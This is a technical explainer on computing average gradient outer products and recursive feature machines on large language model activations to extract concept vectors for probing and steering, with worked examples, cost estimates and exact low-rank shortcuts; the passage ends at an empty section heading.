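# Computing average gradient outer products at the width of large language model activations

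## What is the average gradient outer product, and why compute it on language model activations?

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a square matrix that measures how strongly a predictor's output responds to changes along each direction of its input space. It is the outer product of the predictor's input gradient with itself, averaged over all data points. Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the predictor is most sensitive.

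Statisticians and engineers had long used the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to find which combinations of many input variables matter. More recently, researchers have computed it on the internal activations of large language models to find directions that correspond to concepts such as harmfulness or hallucination. The simplest way to find such a direction is with a linear probe, which is a linear or logistic regression from activations to labels whose weight vector is taken as the direction. A nonlinear probe may fit the labels better, but it has no weight vector that can be used this way. The AGOP provides a way to extract directions from a nonlinear probe, and it can return several, while a linear probe with one output returns only one.

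### Activations and their width

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, maps each token to a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer uses the current vector to compute an update, then adds the update to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its length d, called the width, is the same at every layer and is in the thousands for the models people usually probe.

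Here, an activation vector is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use the last token of each prompt, where the model can draw on the whole prompt. For each layer, n labelled prompts give a table with n rows and d columns, plus a list of n labels (1 if the prompt belongs to the concept, 0 if not). They report that as few as 64 prompts per concept can be enough, so n may be far smaller than d.

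### The definition

Let f be a predictor that turns an activation vector x into a single number, for instance a probe's score for "this prompt is harmful". Its gradient ∇f(x) lists the d partial derivatives at x. The AGOP over the points x₁, …, xₙ is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

a d-by-d matrix. If one stacks the gradients as the rows of an n-by-d gradient matrix J, the same definition reads G = JᵀJ/n.

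For any unit vector v, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of f along v. Multiplying an eigenvector of G by G scales it by its eigenvalue without turning it. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) prove in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* that each eigenvalue equals the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. A zero eigenvalue therefore means that f is flat in that direction at every point in the average. The rank of G is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is also the number of independent directions along which f changes.

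A classifier with c outputs has c gradients at every point, and these form the rows of its Jacobian. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, define the AGOP as the mean of the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian, which sums the outer products of all c gradients. *Aggregate and conquer* averages them over the outputs instead. The two versions differ by the constant factor c, so they have the same eigenvectors.

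In the special case of a linear probe f(x) = β·x, the gradient is β everywhere, so G = ββᵀ. This matrix has rank one, and β is, up to scale, its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue.

### A two-dimensional example

For example, the function f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² has gradient 2(x₁ + x₂)(1, 1). At the points (3, −2), (−2, 3) and (−1, −1), the coordinate sums are 1, 1 and −2, so the gradients are (2, 2), (2, 2) and (−4, −4). The outer products of these gradients with themselves are two-by-two matrices with 4, 4 and 16 in every entry, respectively, so their average G has 8 in every entry.

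Multiplying G by (1, 1) gives (16, 16), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 16. Multiplying G by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so G has rank one. Its top eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2 at unit length, is the direction on which f depends.

Two simpler summaries fail to find the direction in which f changes on these same points. The average gradient is (0, 0) because the slopes cancel, whereas the outer product squares them, so they can't cancel. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores f and finds the directions in which the data points spread most. It picks (1, −1), along which the points have variance 25/3, compared with only 1 along (1, 1), even though f is constant along (1, −1). *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes learning features through the AGOP as a form of "supervised" PCA. In this example, the supervision comes from the gradients of f.

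The same holds in higher dimensions. Suppose f(x) = h(Ux), where U has r rows and r is much smaller than d, so that f depends on x only through r linear combinations of its coordinates. Statisticians call such an f a multi-index model. Every gradient of f then lies in the span of the rows of U, so the AGOP has rank at most r. Except in degenerate cases, the AGOP's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same subspace as the rows of U.

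### Where the method came from

*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) traces the idea to "average derivative functionals", which statisticians had used to explore the structure of regression functions. Because the regression function is unknown, its gradient has to be estimated from data. The outer-product-of-gradients method, which *Enhancements of nonparametric generalized likelihood ratio test* (2015) credits to Xia and co-authors in 2002, fits a small linear regression around each data point and uses the fitted slopes as gradients. In *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014) showed that a rougher estimator that needs much less computation is still consistent. Trivedi and Wang (2020) extended the approach to many classes in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*.

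Engineers used the same matrix for a different problem. They wanted to know which combinations of a simulator's parameters mattered, and they could compute the simulator's gradients. Constantine and colleagues worked with a physical model that had 100 parameters. They call the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace, a term from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues brought the matrix into current machine learning in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. The paper presents a conjecture about how neural networks learn features and an algorithm called the recursive feature machine (RFM). The conjecture concerns the gradients of the networks themselves and is discussed later. The RFM alternates between fitting a predictor and reweighting the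 inputs by that predictor's AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that an earlier multi-index estimator also alternated between a regression function and its gradient, using kernel smoothers. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) lists uses of RFMs that range from tabular data and low-rank matrix recovery to steering language models.

### Kernel ridge regression with an adjustable distance

An RFM can wrap around any differentiable predictor. In practice the predictor is nearly always kernel ridge regression, which scores a new point by its similarity to the training points:

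f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The kernel K measures the similarity between two points. The Laplace kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/L), equals 1 when the points coincide and decays towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth L sets the rate of decay. Fitting means choosing the coefficients α to minimise the squared error on the training labels plus λ times a penalty on the complexity of f. The closed-form solution is α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is now the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training points and y contains the labels. Computing α therefore requires solving one linear system with n unknowns.

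The weakness is that ‖x − z‖ counts every direction equally. Two prompts may agree completely on the concept in question and still have distant activations, because they differ in topic, length or language. The remedy is to replace the ordinary distance with a Mahalanobis distance,

‖x − z‖_M = √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)),

where the feature matrix M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. (Statistics textbooks put the inverse of M in this formula; the RFM literature leaves the inverse out.) Directions in which M has a large eigenvalue now count for more, and directions in which its eigenvalue is zero drop out of the comparison.

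The worked example shows the effect. In ordinary distance, (3, −2) lies about 7.1 from (−2, 3) and only 4.1 from (−1, −1), although f takes the value 1 at the first two points and 4 at the third. Now put M = G. The squared distance becomes 8 times the square of the difference in coordinate sums. The two points where f = 1 fall at distance 0 from each other, and both lie about 8.5 from the third. (Two coinciding points also make two rows of the kernel matrix identical, so the system has no unique solution unless λ is above zero.)

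### The RFM loop

The algorithm starts with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Compute the n-by-n kernel matrix with the current M and solve for α.
2. Take the gradient of the fitted predictor at each of the n training points. The derivative is with respect to the input activation, with α held fixed.
3. Average the outer products of these gradients to get G, and set the new M to G or to a power of it.
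4. Go back to step 1, or stop.

For the Laplace kernel, step 2 has an explicit formula:

∇f(x) = −(1/L) Σᵢ αᵢ K_M(x, xᵢ) M(x − xᵢ) / ‖x − xᵢ‖_M.

At a training point, the kernel term that compares the point with itself has no derivative because the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there, so a program has to assign the derivative a value, and zero is the natural choice. Every term in the gradient is multiplied by M, so once M maps a direction to zero, no later gradient can have a component along it, and the direction stays excluded for the rest of the run.

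*Aggregate and conquer* uses eight rounds for the probe at each layer. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole and colleagues give ten as the usual upper limit and keep the round that does best on validation data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean gradient before forming the outer products, which gives a different matrix that is zero for a linear predictor.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that a poor first fit can still have useful gradients. They study a single fit with a fixed kernel on a polynomial multi-index model. With n of order d^(p+δ), where δ lies between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression mainly learns the part of the target of degree p or less, so its predictions can remain bad. But if that low-degree part involves all r relevant directions, the top r eigenvectors of the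 AGOP recover them, and a second fit in the reduced space has a much easier problem. The proof assumes inputs with random ±1 coordinates. It recovers directions only when n exceeds d, because with fewer samples the guaranteed low-degree part is a constant, which has no gradient. A probe with 64 prompts and thousands of coordinates has far too few samples for the result to apply.

Experiments also provide evidence that the repetition matters. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61. The models fitted the training data perfectly in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before jumping to 100%. During those early rounds, the feature matrix steadily acquired the structure the task needs. That structure was not low-rank, which is a reason for some caution about assuming that a few eigenvectors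 always capture everything.

### The AGOP or a power of it

Papers differ in which matrix M they use in the distance, and the choice affects how much computation each round needs. Radhakrishnan et al. set M = G, while Mallinar et al. and Tomàs et al. set M = Gˢ with s = 1/2. The standard way to compute a fractional power of a matrix is to find all its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, raise each eigenvalue to the power, and multiply the pieces back together, which requires a full eigendecomposition in every round. With M = G, the distances need only matrix products, and the eigenvectors aren't needed until the loop has finished.

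The exponents are easy to misread because *xRFM* sets M = Gᶜ, with c = 1/4 or 1/2, but multiplies the data by M instead of putting M inside the distance. The squared length of M(x − z) is (x − z)ᵀM²(x − z), so the squared distance uses G to the power 2c. An exponent of 1/2 in *xRFM* therefore gives the plain AGOP, and an exponent of 1/4 matches the 1/2 used by Mallinar and colleagues.

| Source | What the algorithm does | Power of G in the squared distance | Fractional power needed every round? |
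|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | M = G inside the distance | 1 | No |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, *Aggregate and conquer* | M = G inside the distance; the appendix multiplies the data by M^(1/2) | 1 | No, though the appendix version takes one |
| Mallinar and colleagues; Tomàs and colleagues | M = G^(1/2) inside the distance | 1/2 | Yes |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, *xRFM*, c = 1/2 | Data times G^(1/2) | 1 | Avoidable |
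| Beaglehole and colleagues, *xRFM*, c = 1/4 | Data times G^(1/4) | 1/2 | Yes |

The power also changes what the algorithm learns. Suppose two eigenvalues of G are 100 and 1. With the plain AGOP, a step along the leading direction counts as ten times as long as an equal step along the other. With the square root, it counts as about 3.2 times as long, so the weaker direction fades more slowly from round to round. For linear predictors, *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (2024) shows that an RFM with power α is a rewritten form of iteratively reweighted least squares, an older method with a parameter p, where p = 2 − 4α. A power of 1/4 gives p = 1 and a power of 1/2 gives p = 0, and lower values of p push harder towards low-rank solutions. This result probably doesn't carry over exactly to a Laplace kernel, but higher powers still concentrate M on fewer directions.

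### From eigenvectors to concept vectors

Once the loop stops, the top m eigenvectors of M, scaled to length one, are the concept vectors. Taking a power of G changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors, so the conventions give the same concept vectors for a given G, although their loops produce different G matrices. Each layer has its own activations and its own RFM, so a model with 32 layers yields 32 sets of concept vectors for every concept.

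Researchers choose the number m. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole and colleagues keep one eigenvector per layer for detecting toxic chat messages, two or three on most of their other benchmarks, and six for a task with six classes. To detect a concept, they take the dot product of an activation with each concept vector and train a final classifier on these scores from all layers. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the layer's concept vector to the activation at every token position while the model runs.

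Steering requires knowing which direction along an eigenvector of G means "more harmful". A gradient and its negative have the same outer product, so G does not determine the eigenvector's sign, and the labels are needed to choose it.

The G in an RFM is computed from the gradients of the probe, a small predictor trained on activations, and its eigenvectors show what the probe relies on to tell the classes apart. The language model's own output is a different function of the same activations, with a different AGOP. Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider it an open problem why directions learned for detection work for steering at all. Two classes can be easy to separate along one direction while the shift that turns members of one class into members of the other runs along another.

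## What does the dense computation cost at these widths?

The amount of computation an RFM needs depends on the number of labelled prompts, n, and the width of the activations, d. Probes on language models usually have far fewer prompts than activation coordinates, so the steps that grow with d² or d³ account for nearly all of the computation. The counts below use d = 4,096, the width of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, and n = 400. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used that many prompts per concept to extract vectors for 512 concepts.

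An operation here means one addition or one multiplication, so multiplying an a-by-b matrix by a b-by-c matrix takes about 2abc operations. Numbers are 32-bit floats, which take up four bytes each.

### The kernel matrix and the solve

Let X be the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the activation vectors. A round begins with the distances between all pairs of rows, and the squared distance expands into three terms:

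‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²_M = xᵢᵀMxᵢ + xⱼᵀMxⱼ − 2xᵢᵀMxⱼ.

All three are entries of the n-by-n matrix XMXᵀ, so two matrix products give every distance. Computing XM takes 2·n·d² operations, or 13.4 billion, and multiplying XM by Xᵀ takes another 2·n²·d, or 1.3 billion. In the first round M is the identity, so XM is X.

This expansion loses accuracy when two activations are nearly identical, because it subtracts nearly equal numbers and rounding can leave a small error of either sign in the squared distance. The Laplace kernel then takes a square root, which turns an error of 10⁻⁷ relative to the squared length of the vectors into an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ relative to their length. A program should at least set negative squared distances to zero before taking the root.

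Solving for α by Cholesky factorisation, the usual direct method for a symmetric positive definite system, takes about n³/3 operations. With 400 prompts that is 21 million, which is negligible here. Because the count grows with the cube of n, the solve becomes a serious problem for large datasets, as a later section describes.

### Gradients as matrix products

The gradient formula for the Laplace kernel contains the difference xᵢ − xⱼ for every pair of points. A direct implementation stores all these differences in an n-by-n-by-d array. This array takes 2.6 GB for 400 prompts, and would take about 800 GB for the 7,000 training examples that Beaglehole and colleagues use on FAVA, a hallucination benchmark.

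The array is unnecessary because the sum factors. For i ≠ j, let

Wᵢⱼ = αⱼ Kᵢⱼ / (L ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖_M),

and set Wᵢᵢ = 0. Written as a row, the gradient at xᵢ is

∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ = −Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ M = (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼᵀ − Dᵢᵢ xᵢᵀ) M,

where Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ is the sum of row i of W. Stacking the rows gives the whole gradient matrix:

J = (W − D) X M.

The round has already computed XM for the distances, so computing J requires only one more matrix product, which takes 2n²d operations. The largest arrays are now n-by-n and n-by-d. In the 7,000-example case, W takes 196 MB, and XM and J take 115 MB each.

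A program has to set the diagonal entries of W explicitly, because the formula divides by a distance of zero there. Any finite value gives the same J, because D also contains that value and the two cancel. The formula also divides by zero when two different prompts are at distance zero under M, and setting that off-diagonal entry to zero avoids this.

The formula also limits the rank of G. Every row of W − D sums to zero, so W − D has rank at most n − 1, and so do J and G. With 400 prompts and one output, at most 399 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of G can be nonzero, however complicated the probe is.

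Other kernels that depend only on the Mahalanobis distance give the same expression with different weights. For a Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²_M/L²), for example, Wᵢⱼ is 2αⱼKᵢⱼ/L². The factorisation fails for some of the kernels in *xRFM*, where Beaglehole and colleagues also try distances that sum powers of the coordinate differences other than the square. Their gradients have to be computed separately for each pair of points and each coordinate. A program can process the pairs in small blocks to save memory, but it can't use a fast matrix-multiplication routine. Beaglehole and colleagues report that a specialised library, KerMac, drastically speeds up kernel and gradient computations.

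### The outer product and its eigendecomposition

Forming G = JᵀJ/n takes 2nd² operations, or half that if the routine uses the symmetry of G. When M = G, this is the last step of the round.

Computing a fractional power of G requires all of its eigenvectors. The standard algorithm first applies reflections that reduce G to a tridiagonal matrix, which has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it. It then finds the tridiagonal matrix's eigenvalues by iteration and applies the reflections to its eigenvectors to get those of G. The textbook count for the symmetric QR version is about 9d³ operations with eigenvectors and 4d³/3 without them. Other versions have smaller constants, but all of the dense ones are cubic in d. Multiplying the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues raised to the fractional power back together takes another 2d³ operations.

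| Step | Operations | With n = 400, d = 4,096 | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| XM | 2nd² | 13.4 billion | 67 MB for M, 6.6 MB for XM |
| Distances and kernel matrix | 2n²d | 1.3 billion | 0.6 MB |
| Solve for α | n³/3 | 0.02 billion | 0.6 MB |
| Gradient matrix J | 2n²d | 1.3 billion | 6.6 MB |
| G = JᵀJ/n | 2nd² | 13.4 billion | 67 MB |
| Full eigendecomposition, if needed | 9d³ | 618 billion | 67 MB, plus roughly twice that as workspace |
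| Reassembling a power of G, if needed | 2d³ | 137 billion | 67 MB |

A round with M = G takes about 29 billion operations, and a round with a fractional power takes about 785 billion, or 27 times as many. The appendix version of *Aggregate and conquer* requires the larger number of operations, although its kernel is identical in exact arithmetic to the one in the main text.

The computation in the last two steps does not depend on n, and the other steps take more than they do once n exceeds about 1.2d, which is some 4,900 prompts at this width. The number of outputs also matters, because each output has its own gradient at every point. A six-class probe needs six matrices like J, so the gradient and outer-product steps take six times as much computation, while the eigendecomposition takes the same amount.

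Fractional powers also cause a precision problem. In exact arithmetic, at least 3,697 of the eigenvalues in this example are zero. In 32-bit arithmetic they come out as small positive and negative numbers, typically around 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue. Taking square roots fails on the negative ones and raises the positive ones to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the largest square root. Each is still small, but there may be thousands of them, and together they can add noise to the distances. Setting all eigenvalues below a cutoff to zero removes most of this noise. Using 64-bit floats also helps, but doubles every memory figure in this section.

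### One matrix at the width of a language model

The table below gives the memory for one G, and for one G per layer, in four open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how models respond when researchers add concept vectors to their activations, and its vectors have the same length as the width of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Width d | Layers | One matrix | One matrix per layer | Operations in one full eigendecomposition |
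|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 67 MB | 2.1 GB | 0.6 trillion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 62 | 116 MB | 7.2 GB | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 268 MB | 21.5 GB | 4.9 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 1.07 GB | 135 GB | 40 trillion |

Doubling the width multiplies the memory by four and the computation for the eigendecomposition by eight. Still, one G is much smaller than the model it comes from. The weights of the 70B model take 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than 500 times the size of one G. Beaglehole and colleagues ran their experiments on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on one GPU with about 40 GB of memory, and used two or three larger nodes of about 100 GB each for a 70B model. The weights alone would explain the difference in memory. Once the activations are saved, the probes don't require the language model in memory.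 The activations for 400 prompts at all 32 layers of the 8B model take 210 MB.

Operation counts give only a rough idea of running time. An Nvidia A100, one of the GPUs in those experiments, has a peak rate of 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. At that rate, the eigendecomposition for the 8B model would take 0.03 seconds. No dense eigensolver gets close to this, because about half the work in the tridiagonal reduction is matrix-vector products, which involve only two operations for each number read from memory.

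Memory traffic gives a more realistic estimate. The reduction performs one matrix-vector product per column, on a matrix that shrinks by one row and column each time, so it reads about d³/3 numbers. An A100 reads roughly 1.5 TB per second, so the reading alone takes about 0.06 seconds at width 4,096, 0.5 seconds at 8,192 and 4 seconds at 16,384. A solver that exploits symmetry can halve this. Some solvers pass through a banded matrix first, which reduces the reading but adds arithmetic when the eigenvectors are needed. The rest of the algorithm also takes time, so the full computation probably takes several times longer than the reading. Even at ten times these estimates, it would take under a minute for the largest model in the table.

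### Repetition

Computing one matrix is feasible at any of these widths. The total compute becomes large because the computation has to run once for every combination of layer, concept, round and hyperparameter setting.

Davarmanesh and colleagues steer layers 2 to 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, which makes 31 layers and, with 512 concepts, 15,872 probes. Suppose that each probe goes through the tuning procedure in *Aggregate and conquer*, where Beaglehole and colleagues try six bandwidths and five values of the penalty λ, with eight rounds for each of the 30 combinations. The total is

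31 × 512 × 30 × 8 = 3,809,280 rounds.

With M = G, these rounds take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, around half the peak rate of an A100, would finish them in roughly three hours. Each of the 15,872 selected probes also needs one eigendecomposition at the end. If each takes half a second, they add a little over two hours. With a fractional power, every round needs an eigendecomposition, and 3.8 million of them at half a second each would take 22 days.

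The half second is an assumption, but a fractional power in the loop means 240 times as many eigendecompositions however long each one takes. UC San Diego reports that finding the patterns for a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on a single A100, with fewer than 500 training samples. One concept in the example above needs 7,440 rounds, which would take about 22 seconds with M = G, consistent with that report. With an eigendecomposition in every round, the memory traffic alone would take around seven minutes, so either the loop used no fractional power or the grid had fewer than 30 settings.

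For comparison, a forward pass through the language model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Producing the activations for one concept with the 8B model, using 400 prompts of 50 tokens each, therefore takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Fitting and tuning all 31 probes takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations with M = G, somewhat fewer than the forward passes. With a fractional power, it takes 5.8 × 10¹⁵, which is 18 times as many as the forward passes.

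Each factor in the product can easily grow. Llama 3.1 70B has 79 layers to steer, compared with 31 in the 8B model, and is twice as wide, so the same plan with fractional powers takes 20 times as many operations. The choice of token adds another factor. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared four fixed token positions near the end of the prompt. Each position needs its own probes, which brings the total for the 8B model to 63,488 before any tuning. The comparison was useful because, on average, RFM vectors from the worst position steered 26.6% of concepts successfully, while those from the best position steered 61.3%. In the tabular benchmarks of *xRFM*, tuning multiplies a method's computation by about 100, rather than 30. Concept sets are also growing. *From Stories to Features* (2026) works with 1,036 concept vectors.

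Finding vectors for many concepts can take little compute. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* obtains vectors for 500 concepts by subtracting a mean baseline activation from the activation for each concept word, which takes d subtractions per concept and no d-by-d matrix. The quadratic and cubic terms come from using the AGOP, so the extra compute is justified only if the AGOP produces better vectors.

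The 30 settings can share distances in the first round, when M is the identity, but after that each setting has its own M and needs its own distances. Choosing the bandwidth and λ on a few concepts and then fixing them would reduce the example from 3.8 million rounds to about 127,000, but the best values may differ between concepts or layers. Probes for different layers, concepts and settings are independent, so they can run on many GPUs at once, although the rounds within each probe must run in order.

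Storing G for every probe would take about 1.1 TB for the 8B model's 15,872 probes and 10.9 TB for the 70B model's 40,448. Storing only the top eigenvector of each G takes 260 MB for the 8B model. Unless someone will need the full spectrum later, it makes sense to extract the top eigenvectors and discard the matrices.

### Where the dense matrix stops fitting

The residual stream is one of the narrower places to attach a probe. Inside each transformer layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) expands the vector to a wider hidden layer before projecting it back. At the width of this hidden layer, one matrix G takes 0.8 GB for Llama 3.1 8B (14,336 units), 3.3 GB for the 70B model (28,672 units) and 11.3 GB for the 405B model (53,248 units).

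A dense matrix is still workable at the middle of these sizes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed an AGOP with 27,648 rows and columns, about 3.1 GB, for a network that takes 96 × 96 pixel colour images as input. Its entries had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a same-sized matrix built from the network's first-layer weights. This comparison needs both full matrices but no eigendecomposition. At 53,248 units, G and the workspace for its eigendecomposition together take about 34 GB, which nearly fills a 40 GB GPU, and storing G for all 126 layers would take 1.4 TB.

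Concatenating layers takes much more memory and computation. A probe on all 32 layers of the 8B model has 131,072 input coordinates, and its G takes 69 GB. That is 32 times the memory of 32 separate matrices, because G also contains a block for every pair of different layers. Its eigendecomposition would take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations and about 200 GB of memory. For the 70B model, the concatenated activations have 655,360 coordinates and G takes 1.7 TB.

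*Aggregate and conquer* doesn't need such a matrix, because its final classifier uses only the concept scores from the separate layers. With two concept vectors at each of 32 layers, the classifier has 64 inputs, so if it is another RFM, its AGOP is a 64-by-64 matrix. However, the method may miss a direction that is useful only in combination with another layer, because the probe for the direction's own layer may not select it, which would leave it out of the final classifier's inputs.

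Sparse autoencoders produce still larger inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, called latents, from a large dictionary. A dictionary 16 times the width of the 8B model has 65,536 latents, and its G takes 17 GB. With about a million latents (2²⁰), G would take 4.4 TB.

Sparsity helps because a latent that is zero for every prompt has a column of zeros in X. In the first round, J = (W − D)X has zeros in the same column, so G has zeros in the matching row and column. These zeros remain in later rounds. If 400 prompts activate 50 latents each, at most 20,000 latents are ever active, and the part of G that can be nonzero takes at most 1.6 GB, regardless of dictionary size.

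Concatenated residual streams have no such zeros, so the number of prompts is the more useful limit there. For 400 prompts and 131,072 coordinates, the gradient matrix J takes 210 MB, while G takes 69 GB. G is computed entirely from J and has at most 399 nonzero eigenvalues, so nearly all of the memory and eigendecomposition are used for directions in which the probe does not change at any training point.

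## When can the d-by-d matrix be avoided with no approximation?

A program can find the eigenvectors of G without forming G whenever it has fewer gradients than coordinates. An RFM on a few hundred prompts can save more, because its whole loop can run in at most n − 1 coordinates. Both shortcuts rely on exact linear algebra identities, so their results differ from the dense computation's only by rounding error.

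### The rank bound

The AGOP of n gradients, G = JᵀJ/n, has rank at most n, because J has n rows and G has the same rank as J. The ranks are equal because both matrices have d columns and map the same vectors to zero. If Jv = 0, then Gv = JᵀJv/n = 0. If Gv = 0, then ‖Jv‖² = n·vᵀGv = 0, so Jv = 0.

For a kernel predictor evaluated at its own training points, the rank bound is n − 1, because J = (W − D)XM and W − D maps the all-ones vector to zero.

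A linear probe with c outputs has the same c gradients at every point, so its AGOP has rank at most c for any number of prompts.

### Eigenvectors from the Gram matrix

The Gram matrix JJᵀ contains the dot products between all pairs of gradients, so it is n-by-n. Let u be a unit vector with

(1/n) JJᵀu = μu, where μ > 0.

(The eigenvalue is μ here because λ is the ridge penalty.) Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives G(Jᵀu) = μ(Jᵀu), so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is uᵀJJᵀu = nμ, and dividing by the length gives the unit eigenvector

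v = Jᵀu / √(nμ).

Orthogonal eigenvectors of the Gram matrix give orthogonal eigenvectors of G. Since the two matrices have the same rank, this recovers every eigenvector of G with a nonzero eigenvalue.

We can check this on the earlier two-dimensional example, where the gradients were (2, 2), (2, 2) and (−4, −4). The top eigenvector of their Gram matrix JJᵀ is u = (1, 1, −2)/√6, with eigenvalue 48. This gives μ = 48/3 = 16 and Jᵀu/√48 = (1, 1)/√2, which match the eigenvalue and eigenvector found before.

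The saving is large at realistic sizes. The table below is for 500 prompts at width 8,192, the width of Llama 3.1 70B. It assumes that J, which takes up 16 MB, is already in memory.

| Step | Dense route | With n = 500, d = 8,192 | Gram route | With n = 500, d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form the matrix | 2nd² | 67 billion | 2n²d | 4.1 billion |
| Full eigendecomposition | 9d³ | 4,948 billion | 9n³ | 1.1 billion |
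| Convert all eigenvectors to d coordinates | none | 0 | 2n²d | 4.1 billion |
| Total operations | | 5,015 billion | | 9.3 billion |
| Memory for the matrix | 4d² bytes | 268 MB | 4n² bytes | 1 MB |

The Gram route takes about 540 times fewer operations than the dense route. Converting a single eigenvector takes 2·n·d operations, or 8 million, so a program that needs only the top concept vector takes about 960 times fewer operations than the dense route.

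Rounding makes the formula inaccurate for small eigenvalues. In 32-bit arithmetic, errors in JJᵀ obscure eigenvalues below about 10⁻⁷ of the largest, and dividing by √(nμ) magnifies those errors when μ is tiny. The top few eigenvectors are accurate as long as their eigenvalues are well above that level. Forming the d-by-d matrix JᵀJ causes the same loss of accuracy, so it has no advantage here.

### The whole loop in n − 1 coordinates

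Using the Gram matrix alone speeds up only the end of the run, because the standard loop still multiplies X by a d-by-d feature matrix M in every earlier round. A smaller matrix can also replace M, because the gradients all lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

Let S be the span of all differences xᵢ − xⱼ between training points. Every such difference is a linear combination of x₁ − xₙ, …, xₙ₋₁ − xₙ, so S has dimension at most n − 1. If the loop starts from M = I, then by induction every gradient at a training point lies in S in every round.

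In the first round, the gradient at xᵢ is −Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ), a combination of differences, so it lies in S. G is an average of outer products of such gradients, so Gv lies in S for every vector v. The same holds for any positive power of G, and so for the next M. Now suppose that, at the start of some later round, M maps every vector into S. The gradient at xᵢ is then M times a combination of differences, so it lies in S, and G and the next M again map every vector into S.

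Let Q be a d-by-k matrix whose orthonormal columns span S, with k ≤ n − 1, and let x̄ be the mean of the training activations. Give each training point the k coordinates zᵢ = Qᵀ(xᵢ − x̄). Because xᵢ − xⱼ = Q(zᵢ − zⱼ), all distances are the same as before. The kernel matrix and α are therefore the same in the first round, and each gradient equals Q times the gradient that an RFM on the z's would compute. It follows that

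G = QHQᵀ,

where H is the k-by-k AGOP in the new coordinates. The next round's distances agree as well, and so on through the run. If w is an eigenvector of H, then Qw is a concept vector.

In practice, this means centring the activations, running PCA with every component of nonzero variance kept, and passing the result to the existing RFM code. Such a PCA only rotates the data, so it keeps everything the loop uses at the training points.

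With n = 500 and d = 8,192, a dense round with M = G takes 142 billion operations, while a round in 499 coordinates takes 1.0 billion. For fractional powers, the count falls from 6,190 billion operations per round to 2.4 billion, because the eigendecomposition acts on a 499-by-499 matrix. Finding Q takes roughly 15 billion operations, but this is done only once for each set of prompts and layer, since all bandwidths, penalties and rounds can share Q.

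The same reduction applies to the tuning plan described earlier, with 3.8 million rounds on 400 prompts at width 4,096. With M = G, the operation count falls from 1.1 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁵. A round with a fractional power now takes 2.3 times as many operations as a round with M = G, compared with 27 times before. Running time will fall by less than the operation count because small matrices use less of a GPU's capacity. Assuming each small eigendecomposition takes 10 milliseconds, 3.8 million of them would take about 11 hours, compared with the earlier estimate of 22 days.

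Concatenating layers also becomes practical. A probe on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 inputs, and its full AGOP takes 69 GB. With 400 prompts, however, the probe runs in 399 coordinates, and each round takes as much computation as a round for one layer.

The result also limits what an RFM can find. Every concept vector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a weighted sum of training activations whose weights add up to zero. The difference between the two class means, one of the baselines in *Aggregate and conquer*, is the special case with equal weights within each class. An RFM chooses the weights more flexibly, but it cannot find a direction along which the training activations never differ.

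### Exceptions

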